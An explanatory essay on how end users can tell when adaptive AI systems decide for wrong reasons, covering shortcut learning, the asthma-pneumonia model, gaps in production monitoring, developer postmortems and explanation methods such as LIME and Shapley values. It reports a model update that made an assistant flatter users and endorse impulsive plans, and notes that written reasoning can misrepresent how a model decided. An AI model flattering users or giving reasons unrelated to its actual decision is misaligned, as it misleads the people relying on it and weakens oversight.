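# How end users can tell when an adaptive AI system decided for the wrong reason

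## What it means to decide for the wrong reason

Banks, employers, hospitals and car makers use machine learning software to make decisions about people or to advise those who do. A developer builds such software by fitting a mathematical model to past examples until its outputs match the recorded answers. Nobody specifies the reasons the model should use. Fitting retains whatever patterns in the examples produce the right outputs, and those patterns may have little to do with the reasons a competent person would give. A system can therefore be right repeatedly for reasons that do not support its decisions. If it keeps changing after release, it can acquire such reasons after its last test.

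In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed the feat. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst explained it in 1911. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. The paper also describes an image classifier, studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. The number of right answers gave no indication of how the horse or the classifier reached them.

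### Wrong reasons and wrong outcomes

An AI system decides for the wrong reason when it is influenced by a factor that should not count, given the decision's purpose, or when it ignores a factor that should. Finding out whether a factor changed the decision may take instruments or experiments. Whether the factor should count depends on what the decision is for, and a nurse or a loan applicant may know that better than the engineer who built the model.

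Reasons and outcomes vary independently. Suppose a bank clerk approves a loan:

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | The applicant's income covers the repayments, and she repays. | The applicant went to the clerk's old school, and she happens to repay. |
| Wrong outcome | The applicant's income covers the repayments, but she falls ill and defaults. | The applicant went to the clerk's old school, her income was never enough, and she defaults. |

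A bank that reviews only defaults will question a clerk's sound decision to lend to a woman who then fell ill and couldn't repay, but it will miss a loan the clerk made to someone because they were schoolmates, if that loan was repaid. The clerk will then keep lending to schoolmates until enough of them default.

Researchers have sorted the output of AI models in the same way. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) grouped the predictions of models that handle both images and text by whether the answer was correct and whether the written rationale was valid. Extra training on reasoning raised the share of predictions that met both criteria from 32.9% to 58.9%, averaged over four models, though some valid rationales still came with wrong answers. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), models from early 2025 mostly got the answer and the justification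 both right or both wrong, but some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Both studies graded the models' written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish a sound reason from an unsound one when both give the same answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small neural network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, the network's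 accuracy fell to chance, which revealed that it had relied on position. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which does well on test data that resemble the training data but fails when conditions change.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem in a large American research project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested extracted if-then rules from patient records. On one dataset, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

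The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die described the records correctly, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But the project wanted to use predicted death rates to decide who could stay at home. A hospital that followed the rule would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

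*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning work and its data, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all hospital inpatients. The researchers warned that any model built on such data rests on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would fare no worse at home, and they planned to check this against records that included outpatients. Their paper does not mention the asthma rule, which comes from Caruana's account twenty years later. Testing on the 4,352 held-back patients would not have exposed the rule's flaw, because they came from the same database and had received the same kind of care. Rating asthmatics as safe would have improved a model's score on these patients.

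Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients. They were certain that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though Caruana and colleagues report no test of this. The researchers knew ways to repair that fault, such as deleting asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might have other faults nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a protection. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too,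 but anyone could read its weight for asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same patients with a model that people can read and that was slightly more accurate than its rivals. The model reads a number for each factor off a graph and adds these up, along with numbers for a few pairs of factors, such as age and cancer. If the total score is s, the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A patient with a score of −2.2 has a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises it to about 23%. Asthma again lowered the score, but a doctor could redraw its graph or set it to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive care explained these effects too, but left the question for further investigation.

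Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, trace the fault to missing information. If the records had shown whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a retrained model would probably have linked the benefit to that contact and linked asthma itself to higher risk.

Whether asthma counts as a wrong reason here also depends on what the model is used for. The slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), call the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. A health insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, and for that purpose the low figure is right. To judge whether a model decided for the wrong reason, a reader therefore needs to know the purpose of the decision as well as the factors the model used.

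### Five kinds of wrong reason

An AI system can decide for the wrong reason by relying on an accidental cue, false information about the person, or a forbidden attribute, by neglecting evidence, or by favoring an answer because it pleases the user. These problems call for different checks.

An accidental cue is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it, like the snow behind the wolves in a well-known classifier of huskies and wolves. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for X-rays that did well at several hospitals but poorly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Such cues can be hard to imagine in advance. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cut the speech out of clinical voice recordings and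 trained classifiers on the remaining silence. On a dataset of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder, classifiers scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings, where 1 is perfect. That dataset has only 15 speakers, and the effect varied across datasets. On smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the same method scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings.

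A system can apply a sound rule to a false fact about a person. A lender is entitled to count unpaid debts, but if its files confuse two people with the same name, it will reject one because of the other's debts. Often only the applicant can see the error.

An attribute that a system is forbidden to use may still predict the outcome. Geirhos and colleagues mention software that predicts hiring decisions from résumés and leans towards selecting men. At a firm that has mostly hired men, being a man does predict getting hired, but greater accuracy would not justify using it. Deleting the attribute from the data may not help because, as Weld and Bansal point out, a model can infer an omitted feature from others that correlate with it.

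A wrong reason is hardest to notice in an explanation when the system neglected evidence, because the fault is something missing. Geirhos and colleagues note that some captioning systems can produce a believable caption without using the image. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs on chest X-rays did not change how well certain models detected COVID-19.

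Pleasing the user, which researchers call sycophancy, occurs when the user's opinion changes an answer that should not depend on it. Someone who asks an assistant to confirm that a mole is harmless may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. This can happen without any intent to please, because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

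### Three kinds of end user

An end user is a person without machine-learning training who operates an AI system, asks it for help, or is the subject of its decision. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) observed that most tools then in use for explaining AI served engineers, and that developers tend to design explanations as if for readers like themselves.

The operator, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car, watches the system act in real time and can brake or take the wheel. Over many hours, an operator learns the system's habits. But the operator has only seconds to judge each action and can't replay a street scene with one thing changed. Familiarity can also mislead. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a safety driver who wrongly believed that a car was stopping because it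 had detected a cyclist.

A person who asks an assistant for help sees the answer and often some stated reasons. The user can ask again with one detail changed, which takes a minute. But people often ask about subjects they do not understand well, so a bad reason may look like a good one.

The person affected by a decision has the least evidence about how it was made. A loan applicant usually gets a result, perhaps with a short list of reasons, and cannot rerun the lender's model or read other applicants' files. The applicant does know the facts first-hand, and sometimes has a right to object. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the examples of a job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit. In both cases, our institutions assume that somebody can work out how the decision was made. Contestability, a person's ability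 to show that a decision about them should be overturned, is weaker when nobody can do this.

### How a system changes after release

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release. The change can come about in four ways.

| Way of changing | What happens | Whose decisions it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The developer fits the model to newer data and replaces the old version. | Everybody's, from the day of the update |
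| Continuous learning from use | Clicks, purchases or corrections keep adjusting the system. | One user's or everybody's, little by little |
| Stored memory | An assistant keeps information about a user and adds it to later conversations. | That user's only |
| Changed reference data | Somebody edits a document, price list or record that the system looks up. | Those whose cases touch the edited entry |

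Stored memory and changed reference data can alter a system's decisions without changing the model. An engineer who retests only the model will therefore find nothing new, even though a user whose assistant has stored a false fact gets worse advice from then on. When a system learns continuously, no single date marks the change. Weld and Bansal give the example of a news feed that infers what readers like from what they do. A reader who opens one story out of irritation may then be shown more stories like it.

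Decisions can also change the data the next version learns from. Suppose a hospital had adopted the asthma rule and retrained its model every year on records that included deaths at home. In the first year, the hospital would have sent asthmatics home and more of them would have died. The next version would have rated asthmatics high-risk and sent them to intensive care, where most would have survived, and the version after that could have rated them low-risk again. An inspection of the model in any one year would have been out of date by the next.

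Even a system that never changes can start deciding for the wrong reasons, because the world around it changes. Weld and Bansal call this distributional drift. To an end user, this drift may look the same as an update to the system.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation convinces the reader but may not be faithful.

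An experiment by Ehsan and colleagues shows the difference between a plausible reason and the actual basis for a decision. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. All three took the same path and chose each step by the same method. A table gave each possible action in each situation a number, and the robot took the action with the highest number. One robot announced each action without a reason, another displayed the numbers, and the third gave reasons in everyday English, which a separate process had generated to sound like a person thinking aloud. Those reasons could suit the scene and still have played no part in the choice. The numbers were faithful because they had determined every move, but viewers could not tell from them why one step was better than another. Participants with and without a background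 in AI nonetheless trusted the numbers more than they should have.

Language models raise the same difficulty because they can write out reasons for anything. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training models to show their reasoning may make them better at sounding careful without making the underlying computation any more visible. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it more likely to be true.

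## What automated monitoring misses and what a user can see

Companies that run AI systems usually rely on automated monitoring, software that tracks a system's inputs, outputs, error rates or written reasoning and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on such software. The most common monitors check whether the system is running properly, whether its inputs or outputs have shifted, and whether it is producing unsafe content. All these readings can stay normal while a system decides for the wrong reason.

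### What the common monitors measure

Suppose a bank replaces its clerk with a model that approves 730 of every 1,000 loan applications. The bank then retrains the model on newer records, and the new version starts to favour people who went to a particular school.

An input drift monitor compares incoming data with reference data, often from training. It would raise an alarm if the applicants suddenly became much younger. But the retraining changed the model, not the applicants, so the reading stays the same. A false entry in one person's file won't raise an alarm either, because one record among thousands hardly affects the overall distribution.

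Monitors that watch each input separately can also miss a change in how inputs occur together. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives the example of a model that computes xz + y + z. Suppose x and z vary independently and are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so xz averages 1/4. If x and z start to match every time, that average rises to 1/2, although each input still looks normal on its own.

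An output drift monitor tracks the distribution of a model's decisions, so it would detect a fall in the bank's approval rate from 73% to 60%. It would not detect a new version that approved 50 former pupils whom the old version would have refused, and refused 50 other people whom the old version would have approved, because the total would still be 730 approvals out of 1,000 applications. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change.

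Once outcomes are known, a monitor can track the error rate, which is better evidence of whether the decisions were sound. But outcomes can arrive late. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more to evaluate a fraud model. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its wrongful refusals don't appear as errors. And if the former pupils repay, the outcomes will seem to confirm the model's preference for them, as the hospital records seemed to confirm the asthma rule.

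An average error rate can also hide a fault that affects few people. If a model's error rate is 5% and then rises to 50% for one customer in a hundred, the overall rate rises only to 5.45%. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, warn that a model can start to fail a subgroup while its overall performance stays the same. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) adds that such failures remain invisible unless someone monitors the subgroups separately.

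Some companies estimate a model's error rate from its own confidence instead of waiting for outcomes. If a model gives each of ten borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, the bank expects nine to repay. This works only while the model's confidence is accurate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that the method tends to overestimate the model's performance during concept drift, when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Only two of the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues monitored concept drift directly.

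In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulation of the process behind a survey on mental health in the technology industry, then altered the strength of particular causal links step by step. These changes exposed classifier weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not detect. Because the data were simulated, the experiment shows that monitors can miss such weaknesses, but not how often they do.

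Another kind of monitor reads the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This would expose the bank's model if the model wrote that the applicant had gone to the right school. It would miss a reason that the model used but didn't write down, and written reasoning can misrepresent how the model decided. *Recursive Governance* proposes an alarm for large, lasting shifts in what a model writes, but acknowledges that the alarm cannot certify that the hidden reasoning is correct or unchanged.

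Alarms can also go off when nothing important has happened. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply chain models in which every drift test gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences too small to affect any decision.

### The argument for user inspection

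The argument that end users should sometimes inspect a system's reasons has five premises:

1. A system can produce acceptable outputs for a wrong reason.
2. Automated monitors mostly watch outputs and averages.
3. A system that adapts can acquire a fault after its last test, or a fault that affects only one user.
4. The user knows facts about the case that the monitor lacks.
5. Users can inspect reasons reliably enough for their checks to be worthwhile.

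The asthma rule is enough to establish that acceptable outputs can come from a wrong reason.

The claim about monitors rests on surveys of what companies do. Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked with deployed models. All of them counted performance and data drift as part of monitoring, but only five emphasised fairness, bias and model versions. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, said that traditional monitoring almost never measures whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it agrees with the review by Naveed and colleagues, which found far fewer monitors of what drives a model's predictions than of its inputs and outputs.

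Adaptation creates faults that no earlier test could have covered. For example, an assistant may store false information about a user after testing ends. The error will affect only that user's conversations, so averages across all users won't noticeably change.

The user's advantage is knowledge of the case. An applicant knows that the unpaid debts in her file belong to someone with the same name, but the monitor has only the file. *Beyond Bias Detection* makes a similar argument about software that governments use, that citizens know things about their communities' needs that experts may miss. But most users know very little about the model itself.

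None of this shows that users can reliably tell a wrong reason from a sound one. If they cannot, the other premises imply only that some faults will go unnoticed. The later sections test whether they can.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

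OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Stored memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

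Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and examined their ratings and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

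The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result, because the model was choosing answers that pleased users and the test measured how pleased they were. But the episode also weakens the case for relying on users, since those in the A/B test approved of the new version. A person who gets a flattering answer usually has no neutral answer to compare it with. The testers who felt that something was wrong were experienced and spend a lot of time with each new model, and even they did not identify the fault.

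### Users who noticed a fault but not its cause

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which users were the ones who noticed a problem. In early August 2025, some began reporting worse answers from Claude, the company's assistant. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

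The investigation found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Because the system tended to send a user's follow-up questions to the same wrong server, some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

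Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users did notice it, but their reports contradicted one another and pointed to no single cause. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Nobody could have told from a bad answer that it came from the wrong server. The case is evidence that users can notice a decline, but because the faults lay in how Anthropic ran the model, it is little evidence of whether they can recognise a wrong reason.

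Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, the system kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it neglected information it should have used. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

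The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two other changes were also making answers worse, for different users at different times. One had lowered how much Claude reasoned by default, and the other told it to keep its answers short. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing any harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

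Even a fault everyone can see may have a cause only the developer can find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' mostly harmless habit of increasingly mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No failed test had revealed it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%.

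OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward signal for that personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers that did not use the personality. Users could see the mentions of goblins, but not the reward scores that explained them.

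All these accounts describe faults that somebody noticed, which may not be typical. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with AI systems and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. When responses from three newer models replaced the 2024-era ones, failures became much rarer, but the great majority still came with no overt sign from the user. Some users may have noticed a failure and said nothing, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss one. It does mean that a company shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its system is working well.

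### Faults that ordinary users found

Users have also found faults that professional audits missed. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examined several cases in which ordinary people exposed harmful behaviour in systems they used. In one, Twitter users found that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, although the company had tested the software beforehand. Anyone who doubted the finding could post another photograph and see how the site cropped it. The paper argues that formal audits miss some serious faults because those faults surface only in everyday use.

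*End-User Audits* presents IndieLabel, a tool meant to make such searches easier. A person rates a small number of online comments for toxicity. The tool then estimates how that person would rate a much larger set and highlights topics where the estimates differ from the output of an existing toxicity model. Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found faults that formal audits had already identified and raised others that had received little attention, such as the model being too lenient towards veiled forms of hate.

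*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people notice possible harms from image generators and report them in a form that developers can act on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that the tool's users found subtle faults during a field study of several weeks, and that developers wanted to include the users' reports in their regular evaluations. But it also notes that no fixed group of people can cover everything a user might ask of an image generator, and that inventing harmful requests burdens the people who do it.

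These audits involved looking for patterns across many outputs, often with many people taking part. A pattern can point to a wrong reason, as it did with the cropped photographs. Someone who has been refused a single loan has no pattern to examine, so the success of group audits is weak evidence that she could find the fault in her own case.

### Whether reliability is a job for experts

Asking end users to look for faults may seem unfair. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that judging a model's reliability takes statistical and computing skills that ordinary people can't be expected to have. Experts should therefore validate, audit and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so. Huang and Grote compare this to the way people trust science without repeating the experiments. The developer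 and the institution that uses the model have to show that it is reliable. Leaving that work to the people affected by its decisions would place it on those with the least skill and access.

This is a good objection to making users responsible for the model as a whole, but Huang and Grote treat contesting a particular decision as a separate matter. If a lender's model is right in 99 cases out of 100, being told so doesn't help the applicant in the remaining case. She needs grounds for demanding that the lender overturn its decision, and Huang and Grote point out that the person affected has to detect the error in such a case. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, provides a right to contest automated decisions, but a person who cannot find out the basis for a decision will struggle to use it.

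A fair arrangement would let users inspect the reasons for a decision without requiring them to. The developer would remain responsible for the model's faults whether or not anyone complained.

### Whether better monitoring would do more

A company might achieve more by improving its monitors than by asking thousands of people to check their own cases. Some monitors already use feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input raised or lowered the output. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* notes that these scores can give early warning because they can change before the distribution of predictions does. *FMMO* (2026) describes a system that tracks both the stability of explanations and performance estimates based on the model's confidence, because neither method is adequate alone. Huang and Grote also cite researchers who regard explanations as a sanity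 check and think it would be more efficient to prepare the data better or use software that detects unfamiliar inputs.

This objection is largely right about faults that affect many people. A monitor of feature attributions could reveal that the bank's model had started using applicants' schools in its decisions. An applicant could hardly discover this from one refusal. The bank should install such a monitor before it asks customers to look for the problem.

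There is little evidence yet on how well these monitors work in practice. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live use. Investigating an alarm and deciding how to respond also still depended heavily on people. If a monitor shows that a factor has gained weight, someone has to judge whether the factor should count. That person need not be an end user, but has to understand what the decision is for.

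Better monitoring would still miss debts in an applicant's file that belong to someone else with the same name. The model would give unpaid debts their usual weight, so the feature attributions would look normal. The applicant may be the only person who can recognise the mistake.

### Which decisions merit a user's check

Checking a decision takes time, and most decisions don't justify it. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile if p × d × h outweighs the time it takes, where p is the chance that the decision rests on a wrong reason, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, and h is the harm that the user could then prevent. Where wrong reasons are rare, most suspicions will be false alarms, and the time spent checking those counts too.

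For a song recommendation, h is close to zero. For a refused mortgage, h is large, but d depends on the kind of fault. An applicant who reads her file has a good chance of spotting a factual error but little chance of discovering that the model has learned to favour a certain school. The value of p is likely to be higher after an update, when an assistant has stored information about the user, or when the user has made it obvious which answer they want.

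The operator of a self-driving test car can't weigh any of this at a junction, so it is safest to brake first and examine the reason later from the recording. A person whose assistant has just agreed that a mole is harmless has more time. A wrong answer could cause serious harm, the developer's monitoring will probably never record whether the mole was harmless, and asking again without suggesting the answer takes a minute. A second reassuring answer still isn't a diagnosis, and a doctor can examine the mole itself.

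## Reading which inputs a decision rested on

A user can start checking a decision by finding out which parts of the input influenced it. Feature attribution methods give each part a score for its influence. A lender might turn the scores into a short list of reasons. Image software usually displays them as a saliency map, a copy of the picture that highlights the most influential areas. Doctors could directly see the weight given to asthma in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues rebuilt, but most models are too complicated for this, so software has to estimate the scores.

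### How LIME scores the parts of an input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which needs only the model's answers and no view of its workings. To explain why a model labelled a photo "wolf", LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the photo, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
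3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count most.
5. Fit a simple formula that estimates the score by adding up one number for each visible patch, using only a few patches.

In the last step, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. Here f(z) is the model's score for a copy, g(z) is the formula's estimate of that score, and π(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks towards zero as the copy departs from the original. LIME then highlights the patches with the largest positive numbers, which contributed most to the answer "wolf". For a text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

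The formula describes the model's behaviour only around this one photo. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such formulas identify the right features by applying LIME to simple models that used at most ten words to classify any product review, so they knew which words the models had used. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. A more complicated model may behave so irregularly that no simple formula fits it, even near a single case.

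### How Shapley values divide the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model gives these scores for "wolf" to four versions of a photo:

| Visible in the photo | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Neither snow nor animal | 0.20 |
| Snow only | 0.70 |
| Animal only | 0.40 |
| Snow and animal | 0.95 |

Together, the snow and the animal raise the score by 0.75. How much of the rise belongs to each depends on which comes first. If the snow comes first, it adds 0.50 and the animal then adds 0.25. If the animal comes first, it adds 0.20 and the snow then adds 0.55. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

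- Snow: (0.50 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.525
- Animal: (0.25 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.225

The two values sum to 0.75, the whole rise, and the snow accounts for 70% of it. Ten patches can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so for real photos a program such as SHAP estimates the average instead of working through every order.

LIME can give slightly different numbers for the same photo. If it weighted all four versions equally, it would also score the snow at 0.525 and the animal at 0.225. If it ignored the version with neither snow nor animal, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.25, which is how much the model's score falls when the snow or the animal is removed from the full photo. The answers differ because the two calculations make different comparisons, so neither is a mistake.

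No attribution method can determine whether the snow should count, because that depends on what the decision is for.

### The husky and wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

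The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photos with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions again.

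| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photos twice without highlights, so a second look may explain some of the change. Snow was also an easy cue to spot because it is visible, has an everyday name and fills a large part of the picture. Both errors suggested the model was relying on it, and 12 students had already thought of it without help. Even so, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists the wolf and the snow among the popular examples of a model that relies on the wrong cue.

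Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without machine learning expertise, recruited online. These participants compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One was 94.0% accurate on the usual test data but relied on accidental cues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, was 88.6% accurate on the usual data but did better on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Participants were good at using the highlighted words to pick the classifier that would do better in the real world. In a further experiment, non-experts improved the worse classifier by marking irrelevant words for deletion, which took each of them under four minutes per round. This is encouraging evidence for ordinary users, but every group saw some kind of explanation, and stray words, like snow, are easy to name.

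### Tests with less obvious faults

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the husky design measures both whether people identify the wrong reason and whether they keep trusting the model. People can identify the wrong reason and still trust the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies animals. Participants saw photos of dogs with the model's answers and a saliency map, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale.

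The maps came from three methods that measure how sensitive a model's score is to changes in each pixel. A sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, depending on the method, and a model that relied on a false cue received 2, 2 and 3. Most people who judged the second model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, such as one trained on mislabelled photos, which received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. But they rejected them mainly because the answers were wrong. When a model reaches an acceptable answer for the wrong reason, a user has no wrong answer to notice. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on the answers because they already knew dog breeds, and might act differently with an unfamiliar subject.

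A later experiment tested whether a warning helps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. The researchers told one group that the models might rely on false cues and told the other nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a saliency map, the training photos that had most influenced the answer, or scores for named concepts, which the next section explains. Their median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were:

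| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw a saliency map rated the faulty model 3, the middle of the scale, while people who saw only predictions rated it 4. The maps raised some doubt, but only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model.

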